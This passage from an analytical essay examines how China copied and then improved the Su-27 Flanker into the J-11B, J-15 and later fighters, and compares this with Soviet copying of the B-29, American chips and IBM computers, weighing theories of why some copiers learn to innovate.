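Rupprecht told Hush-Kit that, based on what outsiders know of the contracts, the J-11B and everything developed from it are illegal copies. The licence did not cover a two-seat trainer, a carrier aircraft or a strike aircraft, but Shenyang built all three. He finds Russia's reaction strangely mild, because Russia imposed no sanctions and kept selling China engines. He suggests that the contract may contain an unpublished clause, that China may have paid compensation secretly, or that Russia may simply have accepted what it could not prevent. The last explanation requires no secret clause or payment, and it fits Russia's need for Chinese money.

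In 2019 Yevgeny Livadny, who managed intellectual property at the Russian state arms company Rostec, was still complaining publicly about Chinese copies of engines and aircraft. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (Ward and MacGregor, 2022) reports that the company counted 500 cases of intellectual property theft over 17 years. That count comes from the injured party and evidently covers far more than fighters.

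### The J-15

A fighter that lands on an aircraft carrier needs a hook to catch the wires on the deck and landing gear strong enough for a hard touchdown. The Soviet Union had developed a carrier version of the Su-27, the Su-33. Ukraine inherited some prototypes when the Soviet Union broke up, and China bought one around 2001. Saunders and Wiseman mention only that aircraft, but other accounts say that China obtained a second in 2004.

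China also tried to buy finished Su-33s. The talks collapsed in 2006, after Russia learned about the J-11B. Chinese sources said they collapsed because Russia insisted on an order of at least 50, more than China wanted.

Shenyang combined the structure of the Su-33 with the avionics of the J-11B to make the J-15, which first flew in August 2009. The navy received its first 24 in 2013. According to Cheung and colleagues, Russia objected less to this copy because China had acquired the Su-33 prototype from Ukraine. China made the airframe, the radar and the weapons, but the J-15 flew on Russian engines until 2022.

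In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat in 2019, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that the J-15's engines were so weak that it had to take off from a carrier with either half its fuel or half its missiles. They also blamed its flight-control software for several fatal accidents. Rupprecht instead thinks the J-15 crashed more often than other Chinese Flankers because the navy flew it harder and had very little experience of carrier flying.

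The engines were probably only part of the weight problem. China's first two carriers have no catapults, so a fighter has to take off under its own power after a short run up a ramp. Any fighter as heavy as the J-15 would struggle to do that with a full load.

Shenyang responded with the J-15T, which can take off by catapult. It first flew in July 2016 and entered service in October 2024. In September 2025 state media showed one taking off from China's third carrier, the Fujian, which has electromagnetic catapults.

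The new version needed nose gear that a catapult could pull. To reach 250 kilometres an hour in 100 metres, a 30-tonne fighter needs about 74 tonnes of force. Its engines supply about 27, so the catapult has to supply the other 47 through the nose gear. The Su-33 took off from a ramp and had no gear built for this, so Shenyang's engineers had to work out for themselves how to transfer that load to the rest of the aircraft.

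### Russian engines and the WS-10

The Su-27's engine, the AL-31F, is a turbofan, in which a fan at the front pushes some of the air around the hot core to save fuel. Russia sold China complete engines and agreed to build a plant there to repair them. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues found in *Powering Proliferation* that Chinese purchases rose from four engines in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011. Even 45 engines would equip only 22 twin-engined fighters.

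The Chinese alternative was the WS-10, which a Shenyang engine company developed. Saunders and Wiseman think the company relied a good deal on reverse engineering. They report that an early version, the WS-10A, came close to the Russian engine's performance but took twice as long to reach the same thrust after the pilot opened the throttle. The first regiment to fly J-11Bs with the WS-10, in 2007, had so much trouble that the air force grounded the regiment for a long time.

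In April 2009 Lin Zuoming, the head of China's state aviation company, admitted that the WS-10A engine was "unsatisfactory in its quality". He called engine production a "chronic illness" of the defence industry, and his company set aside $1.5 billion for engine research. China SignPost (2011) likewise argued that China could not mass-produce modern jet engines of consistently high quality. Soviet factories had the same difficulty with the RD-500's turbine blades in the 1940s.

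China replaced the Russian engines one type of aircraft at a time. The dates for new aircraft come mainly from Hush-Kit.

| Aircraft | Earlier engine | Chinese engine in new aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| J-11B, two engines | AL-31F in the first batch | WS-10 from about 2009 |
| J-16, two engines | none in regular production | WS-10 from the start |
| J-10C, one engine | a version of the AL-31F | WS-10 from 2019 |
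| J-20, two engines | a version of the AL-31F | WS-10 from 2019 |
| J-15, two engines | AL-31F | WS-10 from 2022 |

The date for the J-11B is the least certain. In 2011, Saunders and Wiseman still described the J-11 as dependent on Russian engines. They may have meant the whole fleet, which included many older aircraft, while Rupprecht was referring only to new ones.

The order of the changes makes sense given the risks of engine trouble. A J-11B can usually get home if one engine fails, but a J-10C has only one, and the air force waited another ten years before putting the WS-10 in it. The carrier fighter came last. A pilot landing on a carrier goes to full power as he touches the deck, in case his hook misses the wires and he has to take off again, so an engine that responds slowly could kill him.

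Nobody outside China has good figures for the WS-10's reliability. In the early 2020s, Holderness and colleagues estimated that Chinese jet engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. Rupprecht calls all such figures speculative but has heard that the Chinese engines last longer than the Russian ones. Both could be right, because Russian engines also wear out much sooner than Western ones.

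An engine with a short life is expensive, though not necessarily dangerous. Suppose a Western engine lasts 4,000 hours and a Chinese one 1,000. Over 4,000 hours of flying, a twin-engined fighter would use up two Western engines or eight Chinese ones, and the Chinese engines would keep it in the workshop longer for replacements.

Rupprecht also notes that he has seen no public discussion of crashes caused by the WS-10, whereas failures of the Russian engine caused several crashes of the J-10. China reports few of its accidents, so this is only weak evidence by itself that the WS-10 is reliable. The air force's decision to put the engine in a single-engined fighter is better evidence, because the air force had years of private test results and was risking its own pilots.

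### Why engines took longer than airframes and electronics

The licence explains some of the difference, because it gave Shenyang documents for the airframe and Russian technicians to correct its mistakes, but no right to make the engine.

Electronics were easier to replace because China could draw on the expertise of its civilian industry, which by the 2000s was making much of the world's consumer electronics. The radar that Chinese engineers had to outperform was an early-1980s design, and computer chips had improved enormously since then. China had also bought about 80 Su-30MKKs, a two-seat strike version of the Flanker, in 2000 and 2001. The main electronic systems on the Su-30MKK exchanged data over shared digital connections, so engineers could add a Chinese component without rewiring the whole aircraft.

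Lewis argues that civilian work also helped with airframes. Western companies that made aircraft parts in China taught Chinese workers to hold tolerances, weld properly and assemble parts carefully. Saunders and Wiseman are more doubtful, because separate Chinese companies built civil and military aircraft on separate production lines and apparently shared very little. The J-11 partly supports their view, because Shenyang's first two attempts were very poor even after more than a decade of Chinese work for Boeing and others. The factory seems to have learned more from Russian technicians and a long production run.

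Engine makers could borrow much less from other industries. Their turbine alloys are hard to copy, as the Soviet Union had found with the Nene. Compressor blades are twisted, so the machine that cuts them has to tilt the tool as well as move it in three directions. Holderness and colleagues report that China still had to import its best machines of this kind from countries including Germany, Japan and Italy.

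But China had too few people who knew how to use the imported machines. Cheung and colleagues cite an article which found that in 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five experts on aircraft engines, most of them retired. An advanced engine industry needs specialists in several dozen fields. Espionage didn't make up for this shortage. Chinese agents sought manufacturing data from Western engine companies, and an American court convicted a man over stolen secrets about turbine seals. Holderness and colleagues argue that Chinese firms had trouble using what they stole because many of their engineers and managers lacked decades of specialised experience.

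China also spent very little on engines for a long time. Over 20 years it invested 150 million yuan in the engine for its J-6 fighter, about 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. By the 2000s money was no longer scarce, and the shortage of experienced people probably mattered more, because a government can raise an engine budget in a year but engineers need much longer to learn how parts such as blades fail after hundreds of hours of flying.

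### Chinese combat aircraft in late 2026

The most numerous Chinese Flanker is now the J-16, a two-seat fighter that can attack aircraft or ground targets. Rupprecht estimated in 2022 that China had 250 to 260. By 2026, Shenyang had built nearly 500. His 2022 figures put the total number of unlicensed Flankers at about 550 to 575, compared with roughly 105 built from Russian kits. He believed Russia no longer supplied parts for them.

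Later J-16s appear to have an active electronically scanned array radar, which uses hundreds of small transmitters and can switch its beam between targets almost instantly. The original Su-27's radar had to turn a dish. Rupprecht cites an interview in which a former test pilot who had flown both the J-16 and the Su-35 said the Chinese radar was better. The pilot's opinion is useful, but China has not published the radar's range or resistance to jamming.

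The J-20, a stealth fighter from Chengdu in south-western China, first flew in January 2011. Its shape reflects little radar energy back to an enemy. An improved version, the J-20A, flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. In *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, Newdick (2026) identified the engines of the two aircraft seen so far as WS-10s by their nozzle shape.

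Many observers had expected the J-20A to have a new engine, the WS-15. Chinese engineers began work on it in the late 1990s, and it first flew in a J-20 in 2022. Earlier reports put the thrust of its prototypes at 16.3 tonnes or more, with a goal of 18.1 tonnes, while the best WS-10s reportedly produce between 14.5 and 15.9. Newdick says it remains unclear how many J-20As in regular service have the WS-15, if any. The aircraft at Zhuhai may mean the WS-15 still has problems. But if the figures are right, the latest WS-10 has nearly the thrust of the WS-15 prototypes, so the air force may also have decided it could wait for the new engine.

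More thrust should let the J-20 fly faster than sound without its afterburners, which use a great deal of fuel. A Chinese commentator cited in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* (Li, 2026) credits the J-20's existing domestic engines with this ability, while Newdick describes it as something the WS-15 is meant to provide. Photographs cannot settle this disagreement. They can show that the J-20A has a smoother spine behind the cockpit and, as the same commentator pointed out, eight optical lenses under its nose instead of the earlier version's six, but not how well its sensors work or how far away a radar can detect it.

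Sceptics also have to infer much of their case. In The Diplomat, Andrea and Mauro Gilli judged that the J-20 had weak engines and that its canards, the small extra wings near the nose, made its shape less stealthy. They criticised the engines just as Chengdu was switching to the WS-10. The canards are visible, but their effect on radar depends on angles, materials and coatings that only China has measured.

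Shenyang builds China's second stealth fighter, the J-35. State media showed the naval version taking off from the Fujian by catapult in September 2025, and the air force version, the J-35A, took part in the Zhuhai rehearsals. This proves that China can build two kinds of stealth fighter and launch one from a ship, but it is little evidence of how they would perform in combat.

On 26 December 2024 people in China filmed two new aircraft in flight, both without vertical tails. The larger, from Chengdu, has three engines, and the smaller, from Shenyang, has two. Outside observers called them the J-36 and the J-50. A vertical tail keeps an aircraft pointing straight, but it adds drag and reflects radar. A fighter without one needs computers that constantly adjust its other control surfaces. The films show that Chinese engineers can control such an aircraft, at least in gentle flight. No air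 force had a tailless fighter in service for them to copy. Estimates of the two aircraft's speed, range and weapons rest mainly on their size and shape.

### Whether derivatives count as innovation

The Flankers are harder to classify than these newer aircraft. Cheung and colleagues call the J-11B a case of "re-innovation", a Chinese term for absorbing a foreign technology and improving it. They defend the idea with economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovation often means combining existing things in a new way. Ward and MacGregor go further, calling this approach "a genuine type of innovation" because it gives China's forces new abilities.

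A good test of innovation is whether Chinese engineers could change something without a foreign example of the change. Asking only whether an aircraft gave China new abilities is too generous, because the first Su-27s did that and China had simply bought them. By the stricter test, the original J-11 involved no innovation, and the J-11B involved some, mostly in its electronics. Shenyang had a Su-33 prototype to study for the J-15, which reduced the innovation needed. The J-15T needed considerably more than the J-15 because of its catapult gear.

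New sensors and weapons can matter more in combat than a new airframe. A pilot who can detect and shoot at an enemy first has a large advantage, even in an aircraft whose shape dates from around 1980. Later Chinese Flankers carry the PL-15, a radar-guided missile whose export version has a range of 145 kilometres. The United States also fits new radars and weapons to an old design, the F-15, which first flew in 1972 and is still in production. Few people would call the latest F-15 unoriginal, although Boeing does have the original designers' records.

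Making a new radar work with the aircraft's missiles, computers, cooling and power supply is also difficult. Engineers call this systems integration, and Shenyang has now done it on several versions of the Flanker. But all of these aircraft keep the basic shape of Sukhoi's wings and body, so Shenyang did not have to choose a new one.

Chengdu had to do that for the J-20. It had earlier developed the J-10 with Israeli technical help, and a different company had copied the Su-27. The J-11B did help the J-20 indirectly, because the air force had flown it with the WS-10 engine for about ten years before Chengdu adopted that engine for the J-20.

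## How far behind copying leaves the copier

The J-11B entered Chinese service about 22 years after the Su-27 entered Soviet service, while the Tu-4 followed the B-29 by about five. This interval, the copying lag, is the original's age when the copier obtains it plus the time the copier takes to build a copy and put it into service.

The B-29 entered service in May 1944, and the first one landed near Vladivostok that July. Stalin ordered the copy almost a year later, in June 1945. The Tu-4 became fully operational in mid-1949, five years after the B-29 entered service. Counting only to March 1948, when the Soviet air force accepted its first Tu-4, reduces the lag to just under four years.

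| Original | In service | Copy | In service | Copying lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nene | 1949 | RD-45 | 1949 | less than a year |
| V-2 | September 1944 | R-1 | November 1950 | 6 years |
| AIM-9B | July 1956 | K-13 | 1960 | about 4 years |
| Su-27 | 1985 | J-11B | 2007 or 2008 | 22 or 23 years |

The table understates how far Soviet engineers were behind Rolls-Royce on the Nene, because it uses the date the engine entered service. Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene in 1944, but an engine cannot enter service until an air force or navy has an aircraft to put it in. An American-built version entered service in the US Navy's Panther fighter in 1949, and the British one followed in the Royal Navy's Attacker in 1951. Soviet engineers had bought their Nenes before any squadron was flying the engine, and they finished the copy while its other users were still preparing their aircraft.

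The Su-27 was already seven years old when China received its first ones in 1992. The other 15 years of the 22-year lag include the time Shenyang spent assembling Russian kits.

### Slow fields and fast ones

A five-year lag can be trivial or crippling, depending on how often the leader brings out something better. Dividing the lag by the number of years between the leader's generations roughly accounts for this.

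The American B-47 jet bomber entered service in 1951, seven years after the B-29, so the Tu-4's lag was about 0.7 of a generation. Russia's next-generation fighter, the Su-57, entered service in 2020, 35 years after the Su-27, so the J-11B's lag was only about 0.6 of a generation. By this measure the J-11B was slightly less outdated than the Tu-4, although its lag in years was more than four times as long. But the result depends on which country the copier is competing with. The United States had fielded its F-22 stealth fighter in 2005, so China was already more than a generation behind the Americans when the J-11B appeared.

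Suppose a copier always takes five years to copy the leader's newest weapon. If the leader fields a new weapon every 20 years, the copier has an equal weapon for 15 of them. If the leader fields one every five years, each copy enters service just as the leader replaces the original, so the copier never catches up. If the leader fields one every two and a half years, the copier is always two generations behind. In practice the gap matters a little less, because the leader keeps using old weapons. The United States was still flying B-29s over Korea when it was about to receive the B-47.

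A state that only copies will stay behind the leader because, even if it learns to copy faster, it still has to wait for the leader to finish each weapon and then get hold of one. Its lag may grow if the originals become more complicated.

A state that designs weapons as well as copying them can start on the next one without waiting for an example. Tupolev's Tu-16 reached the Soviet air force about three years after the B-47 reached the American one, although he had no B-47 to take apart. Korolev went further and built the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7. Designing is riskier than copying, though, because a failed project such as Klimov's VK-3 engine can leave a country further behind than a copy would have.

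### Soviet copies of American chips

Few fields have advanced as fast as computer chips, which pack many electronic components onto one piece of silicon. Moore's Law, a rule of thumb, says that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, so a copier five years behind would make chips with less than a fifth as many components as the leader's.

In *Why Russia Lacks ‘Smart’ Weapons*, the historian Chris Miller describes how the Soviet government built a city outside Moscow, Zelenograd, to design chips for the military. Soviet engineers made their first chip only four years after the Americans. But an exchange student, Boris Malin, had brought a Texas Instruments chip home from Pennsylvania in his luggage, and the official in charge of microelectronics told him to "copy it one-for-one, without any deviations". Soviet chip factories used tools marked in inches to make American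 designs easier to copy.

Miller argues that copying could not work in the chip industry because the technology improved so quickly. However well Soviet engineers copied a chip, the Americans would have newer ones by the time the copy was ready.

Exact copying was also difficult. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compared a Soviet family of chips, the 155 series, with the Texas Instruments 7400 series. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later chips had an extra transistor. American factories added traces of gold to exact spots on the chip so that its transistors would switch off quickly. Soviet factories probably could not place the gold precisely enough, so their engineers changed the circuit. The CIA judged that Soviet methods for making these chips were five to seven years behind American ones.

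### IBM's computers or the BESM-6

In the mid-1960s more than 30 Soviet plants were making computers, and a program written for one model usually would not run on another. In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs because they shared an architecture (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on).

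The leading Soviet machine was the BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. In 1966 the government asked the institute to plan a Soviet family of compatible computers, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by the engineer Victor Przhijalkovskiy. The ministry rejected the institute's report and accused it of having no interest in the idea. The accusation was partly true, as Vladimir Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Lebedev saw little point in compatibility because he expected large and small computers to do different kinds of work.

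In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's System/360 architecture, mainly so that Soviet users could run IBM's programs. The Soviet BESM-6 computer could not easily exchange data with IBM machines, because it stored text in units of six bits and IBM used eight. Soviet mathematicians also found that similar programs took up one and a half to three times as much memory on the BESM-6. Dorodnitsyn was particularly worried about software, and in 1969 he told officials that the Soviet Union had about as much of it as the United States had had in 1960.

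Some engineers wanted to copy British or West German computers instead of IBM's, because the European makers had offered to help. Boris Rameev, the deputy chief designer, left the project when the leadership confirmed its choice of IBM in December 1969. Levin argues that the decision was sensible. IBM's manuals were so widely available that Soviet bookshops sold some of them in translation, and the European companies later fell further behind IBM.

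The designers of the Soviet ES, or Ryad, computers adopted IBM's architecture but built it from their own circuits. These circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so the engineers had to rewrite the most basic layer of software, which controls the circuits directly. The CIA reported that Western experts thought the Soviet Union and its allies had taken about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Copying IBM apparently saved them no time, though it did spare them the risk of choosing a bad design.

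Soviet designers could also be misled by what they read. The ES-1050, one of the larger models, used circuit boards with 12 layers of wiring, which Western engineers had praised in print. American designers had since found that boards with many layers were hard to make without faults, and they typically used no more than four layers for circuits like these. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had not noticed this change of opinion.

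IBM first produced the System/360 in 1964 and 1965, and the first Soviet counterpart, the ES-1020, went into production in 1972, about seven years later. By then IBM had already replaced the System/360 with the System/370, which appeared in 1970 and 1971. Soviet computers modelled on the System/370 were reaching customers by late 1979, eight or nine years after the original, but they still lacked the System/370's most important new feature, virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were main memory.

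The CIA expected the lag to keep growing. It predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet Union and its allies would be using general-purpose computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, putting them about 15 years behind. One reason was that customers had come to depend on IBM-type software, so designers had to keep following IBM.

### Whether copying caused the lag

Przhijalkovskiy, chief designer of the ES series from 1977 to 1990, blamed the lag on Soviet components. His best evidence is a Polish computer, the ES-1032, which used the same architecture as the Soviet models but was built with American chips from Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and input-output channels fitted into one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models needed three. The Soviet versions of these chips performed half as well, and the more complex types had no Soviet version.

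The comparison is imperfect, because the Polish designers also used better circuit boards and a newer kind of memory. Przhijalkovskiy also had an obvious interest in blaming another industry. But he describes specific weaknesses that had little to do with copying. Chemical plants could not reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips, so many chips failed. The army required every ES computer to withstand heavy shocks, which made all of them heavier and more expensive, although the army bought at most a fifth.

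Computer design also took at least three years, and the designers had to work with whatever chips existed when they started. The ES-1020 used eight types of simple chip. By the time it went into production, Soviet factories were making 20 more types, including more complex ones, but it was too late to use them.

Copying IBM's architecture did not inevitably make a company fall behind. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan also built computers compatible with IBM's, with much better results than the Soviet bloc. According to Przhijalkovskiy, by 1984 all three were using an advanced type of chip that IBM had in its largest machines. The first ES computer with such chips appeared in 1988, and the factory chosen to produce it refused to make it.

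Original Soviet designs suffered from the same shortages. Lebedev's institute later developed the Elbrus supercomputers, which were also delayed. If the government had chosen the BESM-6 as its model, the new computers would still have needed Soviet chips and would have lacked IBM's software. Valery Shilov warns in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA* that both sides of this argument tend to exaggerate the golden age of Soviet computing before the IBM copies. The ES programme did at least produce almost 17,000 computers, compared with 454 BESM-6s.

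The case against copying is stronger for the chips themselves. Soviet chip-makers were under orders from the start to change nothing, so their engineers got little practice at designing chips. But they faced other disadvantages too. Miller told Freethink that American companies had a huge civilian market that paid for their research, while the Soviet Union did not.

A chip-maker's costs fall as it gains experience, so companies that start early and sell a lot keep an advantage over those that follow. In a review of *Chip War*, Miller's book on the industry, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) argues that Miller should have paid more attention to this kind of advantage. Flamm points out that Western companies that waited to copy their rivals' chips usually did badly too. This suggests that copying was a poor strategy for chips even with good factories, and that weak factories made it worse.

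Flamm also doubts that Soviet military electronics were as backward as the civilian chips suggest. In the mid-1980s American investigators found Soviet bugs inside electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The bugs recorded what people typed, and some dated from the mid-1970s. Their circuits reportedly impressed engineers at the US National Security Agency. A factory that discards most of its output can still make a few excellent chips, though not enough to supply a whole economy.

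### The American estimates of 1985

In September 1985 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, an unusually detailed account of how the Soviet Union collected that technology. The report named no author. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis, hinted at its origin when he sent someone a copy and remarked that the recipient might find its "graphics and style familiar".

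Soviet weapons designers sent requests for Western equipment and documents to the Military Industrial Commission. The commission set a budget for each item and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors met about a third of them. They brought back 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents a year. About half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents contributed to military research. Roughly 90% of the documents were unclassified, so most could be collected without spies.

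Soviet officials estimated that documents about the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved their engineers five years and the equivalent of $55 million in developing a new fighter radar. For 1980 alone, they put the savings from only part of the technology collected at about 400 million rubles, or $640 million.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that such figures might be biased, because Soviet managers tended to inflate them to make themselves look important. The Office still thought the totals were conservative, partly because they seemed to leave out the cost of buildings and equipment. The American government also had a reason to publish large numbers, since it wanted its allies to tighten export controls. Nobody could check the savings, because nobody knew how long each project would have taken without the stolen material.

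The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment. Under Moore's Law, Western chips would have gone from having 32–64 times as many components as Soviet chips to having 4–8 times as many. But the CIA had estimated that Soviet methods for making the 155 series were only 5–7 years behind in 1980. The two estimates may not conflict, because the 155 series was just one fairly simple family of chips. If it was typical, though, the gap hardly changed between 1980 and 1985.

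If the lead did shrink, chip-making machines were much of the reason. They could improve everything a factory produced, whereas a copied chip gave Soviet engineers only one design. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together and then master the manufacturing process.

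Its most useful finding for measuring the copying lag was that the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to bring an advanced weapon into service, despite the years it had supposedly saved in research. Soviet designers used much of the stolen technology to improve their weapons rather than finish them sooner. The years saved also applied to individual parts of a weapon. Engineers might finish a radar five years early, but the fighter still had to wait for its engines and missiles.

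## Why some copiers learned to innovate and others did not

The Soviet engineers who copied the V-2 flew the R-7 less than seven years after their copy entered service. Soviet chip designers were still following American designs nearly two decades after they started. Scholars have offered several explanations for such differences, and each fits some cases better than others.

### The advantage of starting late

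The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that being behind could help a country. In his account, countries that industrialise late follow a different path from the pioneers because of their backwardness. They can borrow advanced technology and find substitutes for what they lack. Fishlow's (2003) review of the book gives the main examples. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital that the country was short of. Russia was further behind, so the state played a much larger role. Gerschenkron expected the most backward countries to build the largest plants, depend most on borrowed technology and use the most coercion.

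When the Soviet Union copied the B-29 in the 1940s, few of its factories could make the bomber's equipment, so the government ordered hundreds of factories to learn how and threatened the managers who were late.

Gerschenkron was explaining how latecomers acquire modern industry, and he said less about which of them go on to invent things. Fishlow also points out that the many countries that failed to develop were not central to the theory. Gerschenkron treated Austria as a failure but built his argument mainly on successes.

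### Skills that are missing from the documents

The basic design of an atomic bomb is public, but the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building one depends partly on skills that nobody has written down. A state that copies a bomb therefore has to reinvent some of it. If all the experienced designers died without training successors, the bomb would in a sense be uninvented.

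Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints their article, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgement.

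*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* also points out that both the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet delay is better evidence that the chemists lacked skills than that the designers did, because the project was waiting for plutonium. Britain is a more striking example because several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb, yet they still met many practical problems and ended up with a different design. But Britain also had to make its own plutonium, so missing skills were only part of the reason it took so long.

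Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds the case of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. Its staff had all the documents from Los Alamos, yet their first two bombs failed. One was too weak to bring down the tower it stood on. But Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, so its failures show the difficulty of developing a new bomb rather than copying an existing one.

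Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. He adds that such knowledge can matter less over time. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, laboratories needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that later bomb-makers know roughly how hard the task is, can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power, and may find a simpler way to make a crude weapon.

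If copying requires some reinvention, a team that finishes a difficult copy has already practised solving problems for itself. This may help explain why Khariton's bomb designers and Korolev's missile engineers moved on to their own designs so quickly.

### Whether weapons have become too complex to copy

In early 2019 Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued, in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, that the advantage of starting late has shrunk greatly for advanced weapons. A copier now needs an industrial and scientific base close to the leader's before it can use what it steals. The knowledge needed to build these weapons is also spread across thousands of people, so a spy or defector could supply only a small part of it. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35.

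Much of the difficulty lies in making the parts work together. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a design with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs in which one part might interfere with the other. Most pairs cause no trouble, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

According to the Gillis, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29 already had 105,000 parts in 1945, so either the earlier figures look too low or the counting method changed. Software is a clearer sign of growing complexity. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

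They also argue that civilian industry has become less useful to weapon-makers. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a very good aircraft engine within a year. A modern car factory could not switch to making stealth aircraft, which become easier to detect if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. Even the original maker can lose the necessary skills. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because most of the experts had left and few records survived.

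The Gillis tested the argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had only a little over a decade of serious experience building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the new type. Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years. Its steelmakers could already make six-inch armour about as strong as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

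China was trying to match the F-22 stealth fighter, which entered American service in 2005. It had much more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia. China commissioned its stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. The Gillis judged it inferior to the F-22 in engines, stealth and probably software. They also thought China had saved little money, since a J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. They put the saving at 14–20%, but their figures give 16–30%.

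A serious weakness of the comparison is that China started much further behind than Germany did. The Gillis count China's faster economic growth as an advantage (3,092% between 1991 and 2017, against 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916), but an economy can grow that much only if it starts out very poor. Germany in 1906 already matched Britain in steel and chemicals, while China in the 1990s was far behind the United States in almost everything needed to build an aircraft. China's slower progress may therefore reflect where it started as much as how complex fighters had become.

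Germany also did little copying. The Gillis themselves write that it had little access to British technology and made poor use of what it had. It mostly designed its own ships to match the British ones. The case shows that a strong industry could catch up quickly in 1906, but it is weak evidence of how much a captured battleship would have helped.

### The critics and the replies

Robert Farley, who writes about military technology, objected that the Dreadnought mainly rearranged existing technology, while the F-22 required new research. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that the Dreadnought's turbines and fire-control equipment were new at the time, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the two cases comparable partly by loosening the distinction between new and existing technology. Farley also argued in The Diplomat (2019) that the Gillis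 had neglected the arms trade, through which states voluntarily share weapons technology. This objection is stronger, since Shenyang learned to build fighters using Russian kits and with help from Russian technicians before it made an unlicensed copy.

Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that some skills take decades to acquire, however much a government wants them. He was answering what he called the most common objection, that a sufficiently determined state will find a way. China had worked on modern fighter engines since the 1980s and had recently spent more than $20 billion, yet its most advanced engine still exploded in ground tests.

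The Gillis' article argued partly against the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had warned that weapons were becoming easier to steal because they relied more on commercial technology. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article, and the Gillis replied, in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). China's fighters suggest that Horowitz's warning and the Gillis' argument apply to different parts of an aircraft. Civilian electronics helped Chinese engineers replace Russian radars, but the engineers could not learn to make fighter engines from any civilian industry.

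The Gillis also disagree with the CIA about when stolen information is most useful. In The Washington Post, they suggested that it might help most near the end of a project, because the last 10% of the F-117's development accounted for 40% of its cost. The CIA had estimated in 1985 that theft saved more time on early projects than on advanced ones. Both could be right, because a stolen design can spare engineers years of work on bad ideas, but only a factory almost ready to use a stolen furnace setting would benefit from it.

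### Chinese aircraft since 2019

The Gillis argued that stealing designs no longer offers a quick way to build an equal weapon, and they predicted that China would not erode American military superiority any time soon.

The forecast looks much weaker than it did in 2019. China has since put its own engines in its J-20s, built hundreds of J-16s, launched a stealth fighter from a carrier and flown two tailless aircraft that it could not have copied from any fighter in service. The Gillis reported that China was looking to replace the accident-prone J-15, but Shenyang developed a catapult-launched version that entered service in 2024. However, the forecast's "any time soon" is not a specific date, and nobody outside China knows how well these aircraft would perform in combat.

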